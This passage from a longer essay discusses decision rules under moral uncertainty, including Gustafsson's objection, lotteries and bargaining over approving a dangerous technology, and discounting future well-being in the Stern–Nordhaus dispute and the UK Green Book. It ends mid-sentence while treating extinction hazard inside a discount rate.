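The appeal of the 60/40 split may be misleading. Investors often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered, so people offered four bond funds and one stock fund put four-fifths into bonds, while similar people offered one bond fund and four stock funds put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd considers whether his intuition about the donor is the same kind of mistake and reports that it survives reflection much better. But the intuition may still come from thinking of the theories as people. A moral theory can't be wronged, unlike a business partner who has a 40 per cent share and gets none of the profit.

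### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson used to defend My Favourite Theory, but he now argues that it can lead someone to follow a plan that is worse in expectation than another available plan on every theory she finds credible. To adapt his example, suppose the donor starts with equal credence in the two theories. She knows that a new paper will shift her credence to 60/40, but not which theory it will favour. If the paper supports the health theory, she will choose between a health project and a compromise. If it supports the climate theory, she will choose between a climate project and the same compromise.

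| New paper supports | Option | Value on health theory | Value on climate theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health theory | Health project | 5 | 1 |
| Health theory | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Climate theory | Climate project | 1 | 5 |
| Climate theory | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

After reading the paper, a follower of My Favourite Theory always rejects the compromise. If the health theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper supports it. (Out of 100 such papers, 50 would support the health theory, which would be true in 30 of those cases and in 20 of the other 50. The paper therefore supports it in 30 of the 50 cases where it is true.) Always rejecting the compromise then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on the health theory, while always accepting it is worth 4. The figures for the climate theory are the same, so she can know before the paper appears that always rejecting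 the compromise is worse on both theories.

The argument compares plans only within each theory, so denying that theories can be compared with each other doesn't answer it. It also applies to My Favourite Option and to normalisation methods that use only the available options. For example, if each theory's best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0, the favoured project beats the compromise by 0.6 to 0.4. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between the theories is fixed. The donor would choose the health project only if a unit on the climate theory were worth less than half a unit on the health theory, and the climate project only if it were worth more than two units, so no single rate makes her choose both.

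Bargaining doesn't necessarily help. If the theories bargain separately over each choice, with either a lottery or the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, Nash's formula gives a 60 per cent chance of the favoured project and a 40 per cent chance of the compromise. This is worth 3.64 on both theories, still less than 4. Lloyd's agents could agree before the paper appeared that the donor would always accept the compromise. But once she has read it, Lloyd works out the deals again using her new credences and evidence, which removes the reason for the agreement.

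Because one might doubt that the available projects would ever depend on which theory a philosophy paper supports, Gustafsson gives another version in which a separate coin toss determines them. The donor can choose the compromise, worth 6 on both theories, or a project worth 7 on the theory the coin selects and 1 on the other. With the same shift in credence, My Favourite Theory leads to an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the compromise.

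A defender of My Favourite Theory could tell the donor to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. She would never plan to choose both projects, because neither theory recommends that. Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan would require her to ignore the new argument and give her earlier opinion more weight than her present one. In reply to an earlier argument of his about sequences of choices, MacAskill and colleagues say that whether people should look ahead and choose the best sequence is a separate question from how to weigh moral theories. This is a fair point about choices nobody could foresee, but the donor knows everything about her situation except what the paper will conclude.

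Another reply is that the truth of a moral theory does not cause papers to support it, so the chance of a favourable paper should stay at 50 per cent even if we suppose the theory is true. Gustafsson shows that this reasoning would also count against maximising expected choiceworthiness in cases where doing so seems right. Suppose the paper will shift the donor's credence to 75/25 in favour of the theory it supports. She can then choose an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, or an option worth 2 and 6 respectively. If the theories share a scale, she should choose the first option, which has an expected value of 4, against 3 for the second. But if the chance of a favourable paper stayed at 50 per cent, always choosing the first option would be worth 3 on each theory, and always choosing the second would be worth 4.

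Gustafsson suggests that expected choiceworthiness may be the best rule available, because even an arbitrary exchange rate keeps a person's choices consistent as long as she doesn't change it. He does not claim to have found a good rate, and he thinks the rule's results would be arbitrary even if all theories shared a universal scale. Consistency is a good reason for the donor to choose a rate and keep to it, but it gives other people little reason to accept her rate.

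### A launch cannot be split

Officials deciding whether to permit a dangerous technology can't split the decision the way a donor can split money. In the earlier example, a technology gives everyone now alive 4 extra years but raises extinction risk by 1 percentage point. Approving it was worth +28 billion good life-years on the person-affecting view and −52 billion on the Total View. The table compares the donor's results with those for officials who have 60 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and 40 per cent in the Total View. It also includes maximin across theories, which chooses the option whose lowest value on any theory is highest.

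| Rule | Donation | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | All to health | Approve |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with stakes as given | All to health | Refuse (approval scores −4) |
| Moral parliament, no deal | 60% chance that health gets everything | 60% chance of approval |
| Nash bargaining, disagreement means the worst outcomes | 60/40 | 60% chance of approval |
| Nash bargaining, disagreement means doing nothing | 60/40 if she would otherwise keep the money | Refuse |
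| Property rights, no trade | 60/40 | 60% chance of approval |
| Maximin across theories | 50/50 | Refuse |

For choices like this, Lloyd gives each agent lottery tickets instead of money, and the winner decides. He points out that when a person allocates many indivisible units by separate lotteries, the result approaches a proportional split. This works well for scholarships or hospital beds, but not for extinction risks, because refusing one dangerous technology does not protect future people from the others that are approved. If officials held lotteries over 100 technologies, each carrying an independent 1 per cent risk of extinction, they would approve about 60, and the total chance of extinction would be about 45 per cent.

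Lotteries also favour irreversible options. If developers can reapply every year after a refusal, the chance that the technology remains unapproved after five draws is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Officials could prevent this by holding a single, permanently binding lottery, but they would then have to ignore anything they later learned about the risk.

A veto is safer in this case but can be just as arbitrary. When disagreement means doing nothing, Nash bargaining gives a veto to the agent who prefers the status quo, here the agent for the Total View. If the technology were already in use and officials were deciding whether to withdraw it, the agent for the person-affecting view could veto the withdrawal, even though the risks and benefits would be the same.

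Maximin rules out an option if it is bad enough on even one theory, however little credence that theory has. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives the example of a government choosing between a full COVID-19 lockdown, a partial one and none. The table shows the paper's illustrative values.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarianism (0.2) |
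|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Maximin recommends no lockdown, because both kinds of lockdown score very badly on libertarianism, the theory with the least credence. Expected choiceworthiness and My Favourite Theory recommend a full lockdown. A partial lockdown wins when options are compared in pairs by the credence behind each. It also wins under the Borda count, which awards points for an option's place in each theory's ranking. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible gives a tie between a full lockdown and none. A government could therefore defend any of the three policies by picking a rule to fit it, which is a strong reason to settle on the rule first.

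### Trading a launch for something else

Trades across issues can do better than a lottery or a veto. Suppose the officials also have a budget of 100 units to divide between health care and reducing extinction risk. For simplicity, each unit spent on health care is worth 1 on the person-affecting view and 0 on the Total View, while each unit spent on reducing extinction risk is worth 0 on the person-affecting view and 1 on the Total View. Approving the technology is worth 30 on the person-affecting view and −200 on the Total View. The two scales need not be comparable.

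Without a trade, there is a 60 per cent chance of approval, and the budget splits 60/40. This is worth 0.6 × 30 + 60 = 78 on the person-affecting view and 0.6 × (−200) + 40 = −80 on the Total View. If the Total View's agent instead gives up 30 units of its budget in return for a guaranteed refusal, these values become 90 and 10. Both agents gain, as they would at any price above 18 units, up to the 40 that the Total View's agent has.

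The Total View's agent can't always afford a guaranteed refusal. At 5 per cent credence in the Total View, her share of the budget is 5 units, but the other agent would want at least 28.5. She needs a credence of about 23 per cent to buy a guaranteed refusal. Her share stays the same even if approval is worth −2 million on her theory instead of −200, so the Total View can't overpower its rivals as it does under expected choiceworthiness. But the officials might then run a serious risk of extinction only because the agent for the theory on which that risk is worst had too little to trade. The outcome also depends on which decisions the officials consider together. If a different ministry controls the budget, the agents may have nothing to trade, and the officials would have to use a lottery again.

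### Giving the public a reason

Van de Poel argues that anyone who imposes a risk on the public should be able to give the moral reasons for doing so. A government could say a risk is acceptable because people consented to it, or because it leaves society better off. If the government says only that a policy had the highest expected choiceworthiness, it describes a calculation but doesn't explain how the reasons behind the different theories combine. This criticism seems too strong for simple cases. Officials who refuse the technology could say that the possible loss to future people is too large to risk for 4 extra years of life, even though they are not sure that those people count. Approving the technology because of a random draw would be much harder to justify.

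Van de Poel thinks moral theories can draw attention to different reasons, all of which may matter. He rejects the idea that exactly one theory is right and the rest should count only in proportion to credence. He also thinks moral uncertainty can create new reasons, such as reasons to postpone a decision or look for a reversible option. He suggests imagining each possible outcome and asking whether the decision would seem acceptable in retrospect. Officials would try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable on any credible theory.

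This could help the officials find something better than approval or refusal, such as a limited trial that carries almost no extinction risk. If no such option exists, approval might end humanity, while refusal would deny everyone now alive 4 years of life, and each may be unacceptable on some credible theory. For such cases, Van de Poel advises not taking the risk or, if a decision is unavoidable, looking for the least unacceptable outcome. To identify that outcome, the officials would still have to compare how bad extinction is on one theory with how bad the lost years are on another.

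## The Stern Review: should future persons count for less?

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the UK government. It called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist whose DICE model links the world economy to the climate, objected that this conclusion depended on an extremely low discount rate. Part of their dispute was about δ, the rate of pure time preference. In Greaves and Ord's extinction gamble, the Total View overpowers its rivals only if δ is close to zero.

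### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the discount rate comes from a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + μ × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if μ is 1, and a quarter as much if μ is 2.

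Stern used a δ of 0.1 per cent, a μ of 1 and growth of about 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 per cent and a μ of 2. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put his long-term rate at 4.5 per cent, which would imply growth of about 1.5 per cent. Preventing a dollar of climate damage 100 years from now is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and about 1.2 cents at Nordhaus's.

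The difference in δ accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between the two discount rates. The rest comes from assumptions about how rich later people will be and how little they will need an extra dollar. δ is the part that matters for extinction. It gives a person's well-being t years ahead a weight of 1/(1 + δ)^t. The table includes the lower δ that Nordhaus and Lint Barrage chose for DICE-2023, a recent version of the model.

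| δ per year | Weight 100 years ahead | Weight 500 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1% (DICE-2023) | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus in the dispute with Stern) | 0.23 | 0.0006 |

Stern's weights mean something different from Nordhaus's. Stern rejected pure time preference and used 0.1 per cent as the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. His 0.90 is therefore the probability that anyone will be alive in 100 years, and anyone alive then counts fully. Nordhaus's 0.23 applies even to people who are certain to exist. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) point out that Stern's figure implies a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction per century. One respondent to their survey thought Stern's number seemed "sort of pulled out of thin air".

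### Inferring δ from markets

Nordhaus chose δ to make his model match the returns that people actually earn on capital. He compared himself to a marine biologist, who can study what sea creatures eat without approving of it. If r is the market return, the Ramsey rule gives:

δ = r − μ × g

The answer depends heavily on μ, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose capital earns 4.5 per cent and consumption grows by 1.5 per cent a year. Then δ is 3 per cent if μ is 1, 1.5 per cent if μ is 2, and zero if μ is 3. The same market data are therefore consistent with giving people who live 200 years from now almost no weight or the same weight as anyone else.

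Markets also leave out the unborn, who cannot trade. Living people may also care about later generations more than their saving suggests. Freeman and Groom describe a model by the economist Frikk Nesje in which people care about other families' descendants as well as their own. When deciding how much to save for its children, each family ignores the benefit to others who care about those children. In Nesje's example, if concern for the next generation is 10 to 20 per cent greater than saving suggests, the right discount rate is about 20 to 40 per cent lower.

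Market returns matter for choosing between ways of helping future generations. If a climate project earns 2 per cent and other investments earn 4.5 per cent, a government could help them more by making the other investments and passing on the proceeds. This is a good argument even if δ is zero, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because no investment can compensate people for never having existed.

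### The case for a zero rate

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives makes no difference to the value of her happiness. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Many critics of utilitarianism agree. *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* (Mogensen 2019) cites John Rawls, who sided with Sidgwick on this question, and Simon Caney, who argues that a person's place in time does not make her more deserving or her needs more urgent.

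Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit developed the case in their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*, arguing that analysts should account directly for each of the usual reasons for discounting. For example, distant effects are often harder to predict, but some are easy to predict and some near ones are not. An analyst should therefore weight an effect by how likely it is, not by how far away it is. Likewise, the analyst should place less value on giving money to later people if they will be richer, but not if they will be poorer.

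This argument is convincing against anyone who uses δ as a stand-in for uncertainty or wealth. But most philosophers who defend a positive δ do so because they worry that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people now, or because they think people have stronger duties to those close to them.

### How much would a zero rate demand?

Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow thought that a zero rate could require enormous sacrifices. Suppose that for each unit of consumption the present generation gives up, every later generation gains a hundredth of a unit, forever. Without discounting, the total gain is infinite, so the present generation should give up the unit. The same is true of each further unit, until the present generation has almost nothing left.

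A more ordinary growth model leads to a similar problem. If capital always earns r, the Ramsey rule gives an ideal growth rate of (r − δ)/μ. If all growth comes from investment, the growth rate also equals the share of income saved multiplied by r. The ideal saving rate is therefore:

saving rate = (r − δ) ÷ (μ × r)

With Stern's values and a 4 per cent return, the optimal saving rate is 3.9 ÷ 4, or 97.5 per cent of income. People would have to live on a fortieth of their income to benefit descendants who would be much richer than they are. The economist Partha Dasgupta used this kind of calculation to criticise Stern.

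But raising δ is not a very effective way to lower the saving rate. With a δ of 1.5 per cent and a μ of 1, society should still save 62.5 per cent of its income. Keeping δ at 0.1 per cent and raising μ to 2 lowers the figure to about 49 per cent. The main problem with Stern's values is that a μ of 1 gives too much importance to making rich people richer. Raising μ corrects this without giving anyone's well-being less weight.

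Parfit replied that if a sacrifice is too great for morality to require, we should say so, and not pretend that the people it would help matter less. Discounting also rules out small sacrifices. With a δ of 1.5 per cent, one person's headache today matters more than similar headaches for 1,700 people in 500 years. Freeman and Groom discuss a proposal by the philosopher Paul Kelleher to keep δ at zero and use a separate procedure to protect people now alive from unreasonable burdens. They worry that governments might not apply the procedure reliably, in which case a small positive δ would give some rough protection. That protection may have merit for decisions about saving, but it isn't needed in the extinction gamble, where Safe reduces people's lifetime well-being by only 0.1 per cent.

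### Stronger duties to those near us

Arrow also thought that a generation could give its own members some priority and still have duties to later ones. Stern later called this the only somewhat persuasive ethical argument for a positive δ. Mogensen examines a version he calls discounting for kinship. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps somewhat less about their grandchildren than about their children. The extra concern fades as the relationship becomes more distant.

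This answers Caney's argument, because caring more about someone need not mean thinking that other people have a lower moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think everyone else should care most about her too. Parfit had objected that special relationships make no difference when we might inflict grave harm, but Mogensen finds this hard to believe. If you could save five people from a runaway trolley only by diverting it towards your own child, your relationship to the child would surely give you a strong reason not to.

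Parfit's other objection is more damaging to a constant δ. Kinship gives people extra weight on top of what we owe to any stranger, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. But at 1.5 per cent a year, a person living 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of a person today. Kinship could justify this only if one living relative mattered as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He accepts that δ would have to fall over time. Plans might then be inconsistent, since a later generation would favour its own relatives, but he thinks this is reasonable when different people make the decisions.

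Kinship also doesn't help with many choices between present and future strangers. Someone in a rich country may have to choose between paying for health care in a poor country now and protecting its future inhabitants from climate change. If she is unrelated to both groups, kinship gives her no reason to favour either. Different people would discount different groups too, so there would be no single rate for a government to use.

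Mogensen thinks these problems may be less serious for decisions that all of humanity makes together. He imagines that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's son and a stranger are drowning, and that the two mothers can save two of them, but only by acting together. Neither mother has a special reason to prefer the other's son to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their sons. In the same way, people now alive might have a shared reason to favour the generations closest to them, even though each person is related to only a few people in those generations.

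The example supports some priority for near generations, but it involves people who already exist, so it doesn't show how much priority to give someone whose existence depends on the choice. Even if the argument applies to extinction, concern for distant people should level off instead of falling to zero. If they always count for at least a tenth as much as people today, the Total View still favours Safe by at least 10 to 1 in the extinction gamble. Kinship would reverse the result only if nearly all later people counted for less than a hundredth as much as people today.

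### Infinite futures

A zero rate also creates a problem if humanity might last forever. Freeman and Groom note that if nothing ever changed, a government with a δ of zero would be indifferent between building a hospital today and building the same one in 1,000 years. It could put the project off for a year without loss, and do the same the next year. If it did this every year, it would never build the hospital, although no single delay made things worse.

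In 1965, the economist Peter Diamond published a related proof that no ranking of infinite futures can meet three conditions at once. A ranking should treat all generations equally, and it should count a future as better if some generation gains and none loses. It also seems reasonable to require continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in each generation's well-being should not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Koopmans had already shown that another plausible set of conditions requires a positive δ.

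One response is to give up continuity and compare running totals. If every generation has a well-being of 2 in one future and 1 in another, both totals are infinite, but the first future's running total is always higher. This method gives no answer when neither total stays ahead. A simpler response is that humanity probably won't last forever. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, its expected lifespan is about 1,000 years, so the expected total is finite even if δ is zero. The risk of extinction is also a good reason to build the hospital now, because people are more likely to be around to use it.

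That response doesn't fully solve the problem, because any chance of an endless future with steady well-being makes the expected total infinite again. But a positive δ doesn't guarantee a finite total either. If total well-being grew by 1 per cent a year forever and δ were 0.5 per cent, the discounted total would still be infinite. And it would be strange to count people in 2126 for less because infinitely many generations are hard to add up.

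### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues asked economists what rates an international organisation should use for public projects that affect several generations. They contacted 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000, and in 2014 they received recommended values for δ from 180 of them. The average was 1.1 per cent and the median 0.5 per cent. Zero was the most common answer, and 38 per cent of respondents chose a rate between 0 and 0.1 per cent. At the highest recommended rate, 8 per cent, one person today counts as much as about 2,200 people a century from now.

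These economists agreed more about the overall discount rate. Their median recommendation was 2 per cent, and 92 per cent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Many did not base their recommendation on the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own figures into the rule, the average result was about 3.5 per cent, while the average recommendation was about 2.3 per cent.

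Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) found in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* that philosophers also supported an overall rate of 2 per cent. Twenty-nine philosophers with expertise in discounting took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. The philosophers' median δ was zero and their average was 0.9 per cent, according to Freeman and Groom. In Freeman and Groom's own 2026 survey, the median of 68 answers was again 0.5 per cent, but only 0.1 per cent among the nine academics they had identified as experts.

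Agreement on a 2 per cent discount rate is useful for climate policy but can hide disagreement about extinction. One person may reach 2 per cent by setting δ at zero and expecting later people to be richer, while another expects no growth and sets δ at 2 per cent. Both will place the same value on an extra dollar in 100 years, but the first gives a person living then a weight of 1 and the second gives that person a weight of 0.14.

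The surveys are good evidence that informed people disagree about δ, but weak evidence about which value is right. The economists were selected for having published on discounting, which requires no special knowledge of ethics, and the sample of philosophers was small. The median is also a poor guide for someone unsure about δ, because it gives no special weight to the large group who chose zero or nearly zero.

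### The extinction gamble with discounting

The following arithmetic is not Greaves and Ord's, but adds a constant δ to their figures. Their 7 billion people per century amount to 70 million lifetimes of well-being per year. If δ is positive and the future is long enough, the yearly weights add up to about 1/δ. At 0.01 per cent, this is 1/0.0001, so the whole future counts for as much as 10,000 years would without discounting. If people make their whole sacrifice now, the calculation is:

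- discounted future lives: 70 million × 10,000 = 700 billion
- expected gain from Safe: 700 billion ÷ 100,000 = 7 million
- cost of Safe: 7 billion × 0.001 = 7 million

Safe and Risky are now equally good on the Total View. The next table gives the results for other rates, and the credence in the Total View needed to choose Safe over Risky when the rival view is person-affecting.

| δ per year | Future in undiscounted years | Gain for each unit of cost | Credence needed |
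|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | None is enough |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | None is enough |
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.02 | None is enough |

At an annual discount rate of 0.01 per cent, a person 500 years ahead has 95 per cent of the weight of a person today. Even this small discount removes the Total View's entire 100-to-1 advantage. At the economists' median rate of 0.5 per cent, Safe loses about 50 times as much as it gains. Treating Stern's 0.1 per cent as a yearly extinction risk gives the same result as a discount rate δ of 0.1 per cent.

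Population growth can restore some of the advantage. Suppose humanity spreads into space and its population becomes 1,000 times larger after 1,000 years. With a δ of 0.1 per cent, the gain from Safe is then about 37 times the cost. With a δ of 0.5 per cent, the growth comes too late, and the gain is only about 0.16 times the cost. The gain from protecting the long-run future can therefore exceed the cost even with a small positive δ, but only if the future population is much larger than the present one and the growth comes fairly soon.

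### When the right rate is uncertain

Few people should be certain about δ. Suppose someone is sure of the Total View but has equal credence in a δ of zero and a δ of 3 per cent. It may seem natural to use the average rate of 1.5 per cent, but expected choiceworthiness requires averaging the weights:

average weight = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1.03^t

The effective rate is the constant yearly rate that would give the same average weight.

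| Years ahead | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.872 | 1.38% |
| 50 | 0.614 | 0.98% |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.64% |
| 300 | 0.500 | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.07% |

The theory that discounts at 3 per cent a year gives almost no weight to people living 300 years from now, so nearly all of their average weight comes from the theory with no discounting. Lowering credence in a zero rate from 50 to 10 per cent would lower that average weight to about 0.1, but the effective discount rate would still fall towards zero over time. The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar pattern when future interest rates are uncertain.

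The spread of answers in the 2014 survey has the same effect. Someone who adopts that spread as her credences gives a person living 500 years from now a weight of at least 0.23, because 38 per cent of the economists chose a rate of at most 0.1 per cent. The average rate of 1.1 per cent would give a weight of only 0.004. Freeman and Groom report a related result by the economist Antony Millner. If planners accept that they may later change their moral views, and zero is the lowest rate they consider possible, their δ for the distant future tends towards zero even if they start with different theories.

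Uncertainty about δ restores much of the advantage that Safe loses through discounting in the extinction gamble. For someone with equal credence in rates of zero and 3 per cent, Safe's gain is about 50 times what it gives up. Someone who is also unsure about the Total View should choose Safe if her credence in that view, multiplied by her credence in a zero rate if the view is true, is above 1 per cent. Credences of 10 and 20 per cent, for example, would be enough.

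It can also produce fanatical results. Price argues in *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* that later people should count for more because they will probably be more morally deserving. Just 1 per cent credence in a discount rate of −0.1 per cent a year would be enough to make a person 10,000 years from now count for more than 200 people today. People presumably can't keep becoming more deserving like that, but the example shows why it matters which extreme rates one takes seriously.

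Averaging the weights also assumes that the well-being of people today matters equally on both theories, since the formula gives it a weight of 1 on each and only the weights for later people differ. One could instead set the weights equal for people 100 years ahead. People today would then have a weight of about 19 on the 3 per cent theory, because 1.03^100 is about 19. A third method, similar to giving every theory equal influence, makes the total weight over a million years the same on both. The table compares the results with credence still evenly split.

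| Theories set equal on | Weight 300 years ahead, relative to today | Gain from Safe for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present well-being | 0.50 | 50 |
| Well-being 100 years ahead | 0.05 | 5 |
| Total well-being over a million years | 0.0002 | 0.007 |

Setting the theories equal on present well-being makes sense if we discount because later people matter less. It makes less sense if we discount because of kinship, which gives people close to us extra importance without reducing what we owe to anyone else. In that case the theories should be set equal on the well-being of distant strangers, and uncertainty about δ then favours people now alive. The third method favours Risky by a wide margin, but only by making a year of life today about 29,000 times as important on the 3 per cent theory as on the other. Nothing in the case for discounting supports such a large difference.

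## The UK Green Book: catastrophe risk inside a discount rate

British officials use a manual called the Green Book to judge whether a public project is worth its cost. According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), departments must follow it for proposals involving significant public spending, and they also use it to appraise regulations. Its discount rate therefore matters for pandemic defences and controls on dangerous technology as well as for roads and hospitals. From 2003 until October 2026 the standard rate was 3.5 per cent a year, including a 1 percentage point allowance for catastrophes.

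### The 3.5 per cent formula

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February that year, adds a term called L to the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = δ + L + μ × g = 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%

L stands for catastrophic and systemic risk, and the remaining 2 per cent reflects expected growth in consumption. The rate fell to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125, because the right values become less certain further ahead. Effects on health and life had a separate rate, starting at 1.5 per cent. An extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer, so the Treasury left out the growth term and kept only δ and L.

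For projects with effects more than 50 years ahead, officials also had to repeat the calculation with δ set to zero. This reduced schedule of discount rates started at 3 per cent and fell in steps to 0.86 per cent after 300 years. The Treasury took the idea from the Stern Review, which had concluded that pure time preference was indefensible where a policy irreversibly transfers a lot of wealth from future people to present ones. The difference between the two results showed how much of the transfer was due to δ. But the reduced schedule still included L, so it gave later people less weight because of possible catastrophes.

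### What L covers

L covered much more than extinction, so the 1 per cent was not an official estimate of extinction risk, although HM Treasury called it "the probability of catastrophic risk". The 2003 edition defined L as the chance of an event so devastating that it would wipe out the returns from public projects, or at least alter them radically and unpredictably. Its examples were major wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete. By 2026 the Treasury had dropped obsolescence from its examples. It had also added a small premium for systemic risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when people are already well off and need them less. A new railway, for instance, probably carries more passengers in a boom than in a slump.

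Freeman and Groom traced the 1 per cent figure to four papers. Three of them used the rate at which individuals die, which one paper put at 1.18 per cent for 1975. Only the fourth, by the economist David Newbery, used the perceived risk that humanity would end within 100 years. Individual death rates are a poor substitute for that risk, because if 1 per cent of people die each year and others are born, there are still people to use a railway.

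These risks also need different treatment. If a project may become obsolete, analysts should reduce its expected benefits and leave the discount rate unchanged. The premium for systemic risk depends on how closely a project's benefits follow the economy. Freeman and Groom calculate that the premium should be at most 0.22 per cent a year for a project expected to yield £100 million in ten years, with a 95 per cent chance of yielding between £50 million and £150 million.

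The risk of extinction raises the discount rate, but the risk of a survivable disaster that leaves people poorer lowers it, so a single positive L cannot represent both. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe before a project pays each person £100. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the payment is worth £90 in expectation. If it would instead halve everyone's income, each pound would do them twice as much good (with μ at 1), and the payment is worth 0.9 × £100 + 0.1 × £200 = £110. People therefore have reason to save less for the future if they risk extinction and more if they risk poverty.

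### The 2026 review

The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom's review after complaints that the Green Book was bad at assessing projects that could transform a region or the whole economy. Over six months, they surveyed a wide range of people who work on discounting, held panels with academic experts, compared other countries' rules and re-estimated their models using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. In their report of 30 June 2026, they recommended a standard rate of 3 per cent.

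They left δ at 0.5 per cent, since good evidence about the public's preferences is scarce. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 per cent for the chance of rare disasters that leave people much poorer. This gives 1.875 per cent, which they rounded up to 2 per cent because government bond yields, their survey and international practice all pointed to about that figure. Adding L brings the total to 3 per cent.

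In Freeman and Groom's version, L is still 1 per cent but covers only the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. The figure is a compromise between the 0.5 per cent they thought a welfare model could justify and the 1.9 per cent suggested by financial markets. They remove individual mortality from the rate and account for obsolescence in the estimate of each project's benefits. The new formula has no separate term for extinction.

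Freeman and Groom also proposed a lower rate for "social insurance" projects, which bring their largest benefits in a disaster. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects L is −0.5 per cent, so the rate starts at 1.5 per cent. Both sets of rates decline over time, mainly because the economy might grow more slowly for a long period. The last column below shows what £1 million of benefits in 100 years is worth today under each schedule.

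| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £1 million in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| Old, with δ at zero | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.14% | £77,000 |
| Recommended standard | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Recommended social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

The recommended standard schedule gives almost the same value as the old test with δ at zero, although δ is still 0.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom would abolish the old test and have officials list the undiscounted benefits over time instead, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. This would simplify appraisals, but ministers would no longer see how much a result depends on δ. For effects more than 125 years ahead, and for the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis, which models a project's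 effects on people's well-being without relying on a standard schedule.

HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They cut the headline rate to 3 per cent and promised to review it every five years.

### How a hazard works as a discount rate

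A discount rate can properly include extinction risk. The hazard rate h is the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given year if it has survived until then. If h is constant, the chance that humanity survives for t years is (1 − h)^t. A benefit that requires people to be alive in year t should be multiplied by this chance, which is almost the same as discounting it at a yearly rate of h.

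| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 500 years | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | about 100 years |
| 0.2% | 82% | 37% | about 500 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | about 1,000 years |

If the old L were purely an extinction risk, it would imply a 63 per cent chance that humanity ends within a century, far above most of the estimates Thorstad cites. Freeman and Groom compare Newbery's approach to a remark by the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation at most a 50 per cent chance of getting through this century without a serious setback. But even a 50 per cent chance of extinction per century equals only about 0.7 per cent a year, and most serious setbacks would leave survivors.

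With a sensible figure for h, the method is right for most public projects. A railway does not affect whether humanity survives, so its planners can take the hazard as given and need only allow for the chance that nobody will be there to use it.

### When the policy changes the hazard

This method fails for a policy whose purpose is to reduce the hazard. Suppose the extinction hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, and a programme of defences against engineered pandemics would halve it for the next 100 years. The money would come from health services, which could otherwise use it to give today's patients 50 million more years of life. The country has a steady population of 70 million, and officials count every year of life lived there over the next century, including the years lived by people not yet born.

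At the old health rate of 1.5 per cent, a century of life for the whole population has a discounted total of about 3.6 billion years. The programme changes neither the discount rate nor the number of people alive in each year if humanity survives, so the total stays the same and the programme appears to lose 50 million years of life for no gain. It would get the same score even if it removed all risk of extinction, because its benefit is a higher chance of survival and the calculation holds that chance constant.

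The solution is to treat survival as an outcome of the policy. For each year, officials should multiply the population by the chance that humanity is still there and discount the result only for δ:

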